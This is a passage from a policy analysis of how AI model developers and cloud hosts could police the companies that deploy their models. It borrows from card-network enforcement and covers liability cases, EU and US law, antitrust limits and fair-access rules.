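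In April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content, partly to satisfy payment companies. The changes did not go far enough for its card processor, which stopped serving it in May. The same week, Civitai banned all models of real people, including those with no sexual purpose.

It is hard to say how much the card companies influenced the ban, because the law was changing too. Days earlier, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The ban did not restore Civitai's card payments, and the company had to offer customers other ways to pay, such as cryptocurrency.

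In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face after the Civitai ban. That would be about one in seven if nearly all of the 35,000 models had been on Civitai. The share that survived is certainly higher, because many people had already downloaded copies. Still, a model that people have to search for in an archive probably attracts fewer casual users than one on a popular site with sample pictures.

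| Intervention | Action | Measured effect | Side effects and displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub, 2020 | Mastercard and Visa stopped payments | Nearly 80% fewer videos | Deleted lawful videos; performers lost income |
| Steam and itch.io, 2025 | Processors and banks objected to some adult games | Hundreds of games removed; thousands of works hidden | Hid lawful works; free ones returned first |
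| Civitai, 2025 | The card processor left | Ban on models of real people | More than 5,000 models reappeared elsewhere |

All of these effects were measured by counting files. No one has measured how many fewer people were abused or how many fewer deepfakes people made. In each case, as with FoloToy's teddy bear, outsiders publicized the problem before the companies acted. Chargebacks would not have revealed it, because the victims were not the ones paying by card.

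### How AI differs

| | Card networks | Model developers | Cloud hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Two networks dominate in most Western countries | Several strong developers, plus open-weight models | Three large hosts and many smaller ones |
| What they see | Amount, date, merchant and type of business | Prompts and replies, unless the contract or hosting hides them | Computing use, rarely content |
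| Countable signal of harm | Disputes, fraud reports, refunds | Automated flags of uncertain accuracy | Complaints of abuse |
| Liability set in advance | Acquirer pays, then recovers from the merchant | Customer covers some claims; other liability usually capped | Mostly left to contracts |
| Substitutes | Bank transfer, cryptocurrency, advertising | Other developers, open-weight models | Other hosts, own hardware |

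The card networks' leverage depends most on **concentration**. A shop that loses Visa cannot easily replace it, because the shop can't choose which cards its customers carry. A start-up that runs a companion chatbot can replace its model more easily, because users don't care which model it runs on and may not notice the change. Cloud hosts have nearly as much leverage as the card networks only over the training of very large models.

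A model developer can see more of the product than a card network can. Visa sees only that someone paid $15 to a company in a certain category, while the developer may have the whole conversation. But the developer has no equivalent of the cardholder, who knows what he was promised, notices that he did not get it, and has a simple way to complain. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot all night may be satisfied with it and see no reason to complain.

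A developer could create a rough substitute for chargebacks by requiring every deployer to show a "report a problem" button that sends complaints to the developer as well as the deployer. The developer could then compare complaint rates between similar products. This would work reasonably well for false medical advice or threatening replies, but badly for unhealthy attachment. Pranksters or competitors could also abuse the button. Chargebacks have the advantage that the customer must give a reason and money changes hands.

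On liability, AI has no real counterpart to the acquirer, the bank that stands between the network and the merchant, knows the merchant, and has enough money to pay. A model developer deals directly with thousands of small deployers that cannot pay much. Resellers and cloud hosts could fill the acquirer's role. A developer could let them sign up small deployers on the condition that they screen those deployers and pay a fixed amount for each serious breach. At present, some resellers instead help banned companies get access.

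Card networks have less power over merchants that can earn or collect money in other ways. Pornhub had advertising income, and Civitai had other payment methods. A deployer that loses access to its model has better and cheaper substitutes than these merchants had.

### What a supplier could copy

Even without market power, a single model developer could adopt some parts of the card system now. For example, it could promise lighter sanctions to deployers that find and report their own failures, as Mastercard does for acquirers. A start-up that discovers minors getting past its age check currently has reason to keep quiet. Reporting the problem would be safer if the developer's rules then gave the start-up 30 days to fix the check without losing access, but suspended it immediately if someone else reported the problem first.

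The developer could also sort its customers into levels. Card security levels depend on the number of transactions, which would be a poor guide for AI because a small chatbot for teenagers can be more dangerous than a widely used tool for sorting invoices. Levels based on both the number of users and the type of product would make more sense. Mastercard takes the type of business into account by requiring banks to register adult, gambling and pharmacy merchants separately.

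Mastercard's rules for online gambling are an even closer model. Before an American sports betting or casino site can take Mastercard payments, a qualified independent third party must certify that the site has effective age and location checks. The certificate must include screenshots of the age check, and it cannot come from the merchant or its acquirer. Anthropic's usage policy has no requirement this specific for companion chatbots. A developer could require the same kind of certificate from any deployer whose product poses serious risks to minors, along with a test account like the one adult sites must provide.

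If several developers agreed to share a list of banned deployers, they could borrow Mastercard's fixed reasons for listing, five-year limit and search by owner. They should not copy its appeals procedure, which leaves the merchant dependent on the bank that listed it.

The screening rules would be the easiest for a cloud host to copy, because it already knows who pays and could repeat its checks when a customer changes owner or starts a different kind of business. It could also take a deposit from new customers, much as acquirers hold reserves, and keep part of it after a proven breach. This would give the host a penalty harsher than a warning but milder than a shutdown. Large customers would probably refuse to pay a deposit, and small ones might choose a host that doesn't ask for one.

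Neither kind of supplier can make itself as hard to replace as Visa. But most companion chatbots also take cards, and Mastercard already forbids merchants to sell certain AI-generated images. It could also add companion chatbots to the businesses that banks must register, and require the same outside certificate for age checks that it requires of American betting sites. Switching to an open-weight model would not let a start-up avoid these rules, but relying on advertising instead of card payments would, and a free chatbot may be the kind that appeals most to teenagers without a card.

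## Liability, competition law and the dispute over private rule-making

If a deployer harms someone, the AI supplier's share of the liability depends on courts and legislatures that have only begun to consider the question. That share largely determines whether policing deployers is worth the supplier's money. AI suppliers have no equivalent of Mastercard's published fines, which let a bank know roughly what it risks by accepting a careless merchant.

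### When enforcement pays

Let *p* be the chance that a deployer causes serious harm in a given year, and *H* the cost of that harm. The supplier would pay a share of it, *s*, in damages, settlements and legal fees. Cutting the deployer off costs the supplier a profit margin, *M*, and checking whether the deployer is unsafe costs *C*. The supplier gains by acting when:

s × p × H > M + C

Suppose, using invented figures, that the companion chatbot start-up has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm, or an expected harm of $100,000 a year. The model developer earns $8,000 a year from the start-up and would spend $4,000 on checking it, so checking it and cutting it off would cost $12,000. Cutting it off therefore saves the developer money only if the developer is liable for more than 12% of the harm. At 5%, it expects to pay $5,000 and leaves the start-up alone. At 50%, it expects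 to pay $50,000 and cuts the start-up off.

The developer could also require a better age check. Suppose this costs it $5,000 in checking and lost revenue and reduces the expected harm to $25,000. The table shows what each choice would cost the developer.

| Developer's share | Do nothing | Require a better age check | Cut the start-up off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **$5,000** | $6,250 | $12,000 |
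| 20% | $20,000 | **$10,000** | $12,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $17,500 | **$12,000** |

More liability is therefore not always better. With these figures, the developer ignores the problem if its share of the liability is below about 7%, requires a fix if the share is between 7% and 28%, and drops the customer if it is higher.

Dropping the customer can be the best choice for a developer that faces heavy liability, even if it does little to reduce harm. If 90% of the harm moves to a rival supplier, the expected harm falls only from $100,000 to $90,000, whereas the better age check would have reduced it to $25,000. But the developer is no longer liable for any of the remaining $90,000.

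The calculation also assumes that the developer checks only the dangerous start-up. If it has to check 20 customers to find the unsafe one, checking costs $80,000, and cutting that customer off pays only if the developer's share is above 88%. If automated flags narrow the search to three customers, the threshold falls to 20%. Better detection can therefore encourage enforcement as much as stricter liability does.

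### The claims against Google

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. She also sued Google, which was a cloud host and investor for the company. According to her complaint, Google began supplying computing power in May 2023 and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired its two founders, who had previously worked on chatbots at Google.

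In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss claims that Google was liable as a component manufacturer and for aiding Character Technologies' wrongdoing. At that stage, the judge had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true.

Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. It would not have been enough to allege that the start-up used technology similar to what Google had published.

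The aiding claim required Google to have had actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and to have given substantial help. As evidence of knowledge, Garcia pointed to Google's own research on the dangers of LaMDA, the model on which she says the founders built Character.AI. On substantial help, Google could draw support from a 2023 Supreme Court decision rejecting a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists who used its service just as everyone else did. The judge found Google's position different because the complaint alleged that it sold its services only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character.AI's needs.

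Google told Law360, for *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it had not created, designed or managed any part of the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the finding on knowledge might not have survived later evidence, since Google or the start-up could have fixed the problems after the early research. Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court tested that finding against later evidence or decided what share Google should pay.

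The ruling is more worrying for model developers than for ordinary cloud hosts. A model is much more obviously a component of a chatbot than rented computing power is. A developer whose model encourages self-harm could face the first kind of claim even if it knew nothing about the deployer. A missing age check is harder to blame on the developer, because the start-up built the part at fault. A cloud host that sells a standard service to anyone can argue that it is in the same position as Twitter.

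### Microsoft and other investors

Microsoft faces a claim based partly on its influence over OpenAI. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her, sued both companies in California. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid delusions, and that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. The estate is also suing twenty unidentified OpenAI employees and investors.

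If Microsoft gave that approval through the two companies' joint safety board, a condition meant to make the product safer could help the estate prove its case. An investor with no say over releases would be harder to sue.

Investors without such a role have strong protection. The Florida court said that to hold a company's shareholders personally liable in that state, a plaintiff must show that they dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and thereby caused the injury. A venture fund that holds back $4 million until a chatbot passes a safety test falls far short of that standard.

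### What American lawmakers propose

Most of the recent proposals in Congress would increase the developer's share of liability. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, individuals and attorneys general could sue developers over defective designs or failures to warn.

Leake & Andersson explain in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that the bill would also stop developers from imposing terms on deployers that unreasonably limit the developers' liability. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place. This could make displacement less attractive, because a start-up that left a strict American developer for a free foreign model might take on the foreign developer's liability.

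The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes voiding any business contract that shifts a leading developer's liability to someone else. Its model product liability bill would let a victim collect the full amount from the developer, a distributor or the deployer, and those companies would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would bar forced arbitration and impose strict liability, under which a developer would pay even if it had been careful.

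Other proposals respond to this year's hacking by AI agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

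*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This rule fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, but it fits the companion chatbot less well, because the person harmed is usually the user, and a weak age check is the deployer's decision rather than an action by the model. Unless the final text is broader, the act may do little to make developers police customers that run such chatbots.

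Illinois has considered moving in the other direction. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for very large harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill covers events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It would reduce the developer's share of liability for these harms to zero whether the developer had been careful or merely negligent. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

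### Duties along the supply chain in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to different companies in the AI supply chain, though its vocabulary is confusing. A company that sells a chatbot under its own name is usually a "provider" of an AI system, even if another company made the model. A "deployer" under the act is an organization that uses an AI system in its work.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical documentation to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Since the same month, the companion chatbot start-up has had to tell its users that they are talking to AI. An earlier rule bars it from exploiting users' age in ways that distort their behavior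 and cause significant harm.

The act has fuller rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. The provider of such a system and the companies that supply its parts must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. These rules give the provider rights against its supplier, the reverse of what a usage policy does. They are not yet in force, and a package of amendments known as the omnibus has postponed most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

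Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology industry association, prefers Europe's division of duties to New York's RAISE Act, which places them all on the developers of leading models. It argues that developers cannot anticipate or control everything their customers might do. The association's members include large AI suppliers, which would benefit from sharing the burden, but the argument is sound for failures such as a missing age check. Research cited by Ansari finds that the EU act still leaves largely unresolved who is accountable for harms at the deployment stage.

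The AI Act contains no general right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October, while the center-right replied that the AI Act was enough. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

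Europe's new general law on defective products covers software and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, and recover the full amount from either. It also covers medically recognized psychological harm. A model inside a chatbot would probably qualify as a component. In that case, the model's developer could have to pay the full claim in Europe if the model was defective and the start-up that made the chatbot could not pay.

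### Whether audit rights create liability

A supplier might avoid audit rights for fear of being held liable if it doesn't use them. American law gives it some reassurance. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers at foreign factories sued Walmart for failing to enforce its code of conduct for suppliers. A federal appeals court rejected their claims because Walmart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised to inspect them.

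Using the right and then doing nothing is more dangerous. In Garcia's case, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida stressed that aiding requires actual knowledge. Earlier courts had decided that a bank did not have such knowledge merely because it ignored warning signs on a customer's account. But another bank could not avoid a claim over a Ponzi scheme, because its own investigator had allegedly examined the fraudster's accounts and quickly found unusual activity.

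These cases suggest that, in the chatbot example, a developer that never uses its audit right faces little extra risk from an aiding claim. If its auditor reports that fourteen-year-olds can easily sign up and it keeps supplying the start-up anyway, it may have created the best evidence against itself, so suppliers have an incentive not to check. A public promise to audit every customer would also be risky, since people could argue that they had relied on it. And once a supplier has forced a customer to change, plaintiffs can cite that as evidence of its power, as happened to Visa in the MindGeek case.

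Congress faced a similar problem in the 1990s. One court excused the online service CompuServe, which did not moderate its users' posts, from liability for them. A New York court later treated Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it did moderate them. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services whether or not they moderate. Services could then look for harmful posts without becoming liable for them, but the law also protects services that do nothing about what they find. A narrower rule for AI suppliers could keep an audit's findings from being used in court only if the supplier had demanded a fix within, say, 30 days.

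### Competition law

American antitrust law largely lets a company acting alone choose its customers. The main exception is for a company that refuses to deal in order to gain or keep a monopoly, and courts apply it narrowly. Because the market has several strong model developers, a developer that used a safety rule as a pretext for hurting a rival would probably escape antitrust liability. A deployer in Cursor's position therefore has to rely mainly on its contract.

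The law is much stricter when suppliers act together. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed a guild and refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The guild sent shoppers to check the shops, audited its own members, fined them and ran its own tribunals. It said it was only stopping theft, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), objecting in part that it had become "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and courts. AI developers that jointly boycotted companies suspected of distillation would invite the same objection.

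Safety is not an automatic defense to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association said prevented cheap and dangerous work. Competitors may still help write technical safety standards if the process is fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with 230 recruits to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used code, and the Court let a plastic conduit manufacturer's claim stand. The safest course for model developers is probably to let a body with balanced membership write a standard for age checks, and then for each developer to decide on its own whether to require it.

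European law places more limits on a single company if it dominates a market. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, Google's system for car screens. The court held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app can survive without access, because Google had opened the platform to outside developers. Google could defend a refusal by showing that access would compromise the platform's security. A dominant AI supplier could presumably defend a safety condition the same way, but it would need evidence.

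Competition authorities scrutinize suppliers especially closely when they compete with their customers. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own. Meta had argued that the chatbots strained its systems. A model developer that runs a companion chatbot would face less legal risk if it published its conditions in advance, applied them to its own product, and could show that its product had passed the test that rivals failed. Neither American nor European competition law generally requires these steps of a supplier without market power, so a smaller developer can favor its own product with little legal risk.

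### Switching cloud providers

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud host. Customers can be required to give no more than two months' notice. The host must then help them move their data and software, normally within 30 days, and from January 12, 2027 may not charge for the switch. The act is meant to prevent hosts from trapping customers, but it also weakens a host's safety conditions, because a start-up that objects to an audit could move to a host that doesn't require one.

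The rules do not protect a customer whose provider cuts it off, as Constantin noted of Cursor. If the host suspended the companion chatbot, the start-up could not rely on the two months' notice or the transition period to keep its app running. It is also unclear how far the act covers access to a model rather than rented computing power.

### The case for and against private rules

Supporters of supplier conditions can point out that legislatures move slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. A developer can change its usage policy in weeks, and its engineers know what its models can do before regulators have seen them.

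Private rules are also easier to apply across borders, because a supplier can set the same condition in every country it serves without waiting for a treaty. A regulator in California would struggle to inspect a toy company in Singapore, but OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, could cut off that company's access to its models.

Critics' most fundamental objection is that nobody elected the suppliers. In a joint letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argue that the government, not AI companies, must set binding safety standards, and that independent audits must be mandatory. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, made the same point when she announced the bill's outline, saying, "No industry gets to police itself". Her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety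 Legislation* (2026), describes the bill as a floor that states may exceed.

Both statements are about developers regulating themselves. The objection to developers regulating other companies is slightly different. A developer writing rules for its customers has less reason to be too lenient, since someone else bears most of the cost, but it may be strict about conduct that threatens its revenue or reputation and careless about the rest. Developers have worked hard to catch distillers, while their contracts barely mention reports of harm to users.

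Private rules are also inconsistent, so the same chatbot may comply with one developer's policy and break another's. The second developer can then suspend the start-up that runs it without giving it a right to an independent appeal. The public has no vote on these rules and often can't find out how a supplier applies them. Legislatures also write inconsistent laws, but a company can challenge those in court.

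OpenAI may sincerely believe that limited liability encourages openness, but it would also save money if the Illinois bill it supports passed. When suppliers ask for the power to police deployers while seeking to limit their own liability, people will reasonably suspect their motives.

### Fair access in banking

American politicians have taken the objection to private gatekeepers furthest in banking. From 2013 to 2017, the Justice Department's Operation Choke Point investigated banks that handled payments for businesses the department considered prone to fraud, such as payday lenders. Critics accused the government of using banks to punish legal businesses it disliked. They later accused banks of punishing gun makers, oil companies and others on their own initiative.

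In November 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a fair-access rule for the largest of them. A bank could have refused a customer a service it generally offered only if it documented that the customer failed quantitative, impartial, risk-based standards set in advance by the bank. The rule would also have barred banks from coordinating refusals, or from refusing a customer to help a business they had a financial interest in. The OCC finalized a version in January 2021 but paused it two weeks later, after a change of president, and it never took effect.

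President Trump revived the policy in August 2025 with an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". He directed regulators to stop using reputational risk as a reason to press banks about their customers, and to look for past cases where banks had refused customers on political or religious grounds. In December 2025 the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023.

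Some of these ideas would work well for AI. Under a similar rule, a developer could not refuse all companion chatbots, but it could refuse one whose age check let through more than 10% of test attempts. It would have to show the start-up the results. The ban on refusing customers for the supplier's own financial benefit would directly address cases like Cursor's. The ban on coordination would prohibit a shared blacklist that excluded companies automatically.

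But a developer may have good reason to distrust an applicant that wants help with virology and gives evasive answers, even if it cannot quantify the risk. Banks similarly complained about losing the freedom to use their judgment. The argument for compulsory access is also stronger for banks, which rely on public deposit insurance and provide a service that almost no business can do without. A start-up refused by one model developer can usually find another.

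Fair-access rules can also conflict with liability. A bank that must accept a lawful but risky customer, and must also pay when that customer breaks the rules, cannot protect itself. If lawmakers raised an AI supplier's share of the damages and also limited its right to refuse customers, they would need to exempt it from liability for harm caused by customers it had to accept.

Politicians can also apply the principle of fair access selectively. The administration that defends gun makers' access to banks also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop two restrictions. A rule that let officials decide which refusals are political would shift arbitrary power from companies to the government.

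### Regulating deployers directly

The most obvious alternative to private rules is government regulation of deployers. California has regulated companion chatbots this way since January 2026. Its law, SB 243, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Unlike a model developer's usage policy, the law applies to operators whichever model they use, even an open-weight one. But the duties to minors apply only when the operator knows a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to check ages.

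Williams and colleagues examine the wider choice for companies that modify models, for instance by further training. Their study leaves out companies that use a model as it is, so it applies to the companion chatbot only if the start-up has altered the model. They compare three approaches:

- **Regulate the companies that modify models.** They might have to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. But there are a great many of these companies, the burden could fall hardest on small ones, and some know too little about the original model to assess its risks.
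- **Regulate the original developer.** It might have to build in safeguards and limit modifications. It cannot foresee every change, however, and may become too restrictive. A regulator may also be unable to step in if the developer's measures fail.
- **Clarify existing liability law and publish voluntary guidance.** This keeps regulation narrow but may not reduce the risk enough.

They recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and some duties on original developers to reduce the risks from modification. If companies that modify models can still raise risks to an unacceptable level, governments should add targeted rules for them. The EU has begun cautiously, with Commission guidelines from July 2025 that generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

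This order makes sense for dangerous capabilities, which the original developer understands best. It works less well for age checks and human review, which the deployer controls entirely. Those practices need rules for deployers from the start, though a regulator with a small staff could still use suppliers' help to find companies that ignore them.

### Public standards with private enforcement

Lawmakers could combine the two by writing the minimum standard themselves and requiring suppliers to enforce it. For the companion chatbot, the arrangement might work like this:

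1. A regulator defines an adequate age check and approves independent testers.
2. The start-up gives its model developer a current certificate from one of them.
3. If a test fails, the developer tells the start-up which rule it broke, shows it the evidence and gives it 30 days to fix the problem. The developer can suspend it sooner if users are in immediate danger.
4. The start-up can appeal to a body that neither company controls.
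5. The developer reports how many customers it warned, suspended and restored, and the regulator checks a sample of its decisions.

Several of these parts have a precedent in a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces and app stores. The regulation requires a platform to give a business reasons for suspending it, and usually 30 days' notice before ending its service. Larger platforms must also run a free complaints system and publish figures on its results. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation because it overlapped with newer laws. The regulation does not cover a developer that only sells access to a model, but it shows that large technology companies can operate such a procedure.

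Liability could depend on whether the supplier followed the procedure. In the invented example, suppose the developer's share is 50% if it supplies a start-up without a certificate and 5% if it has one. Doing nothing still costs the developer $50,000 a year, and cutting the start-up off costs $12,000. Requiring the age check now costs only $6,250:

5% × $25,000 + $5,000 = $6,250

The developer would then prefer fixing the problem to dropping the customer, even though its liability for doing nothing is unchanged. The result depends on the test being good. If a start-up can get a certificate for an age check that teenagers easily defeat, the developer has bought protection from lawsuits for $5,000 and children are no safer. The regulator would have to retest certified products itself and suspend testers whose results it could not reproduce.

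Every developer serving the market would have to ask start-ups for the same certificate, so a start-up could not avoid the check by changing suppliers. Because a public authority would set the standard, developers would not need to agree on it among themselves, which would remove much of the antitrust risk. A start-up that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would have no supplier to check its certificate, so the regulator would have to deal with that start-up directly.
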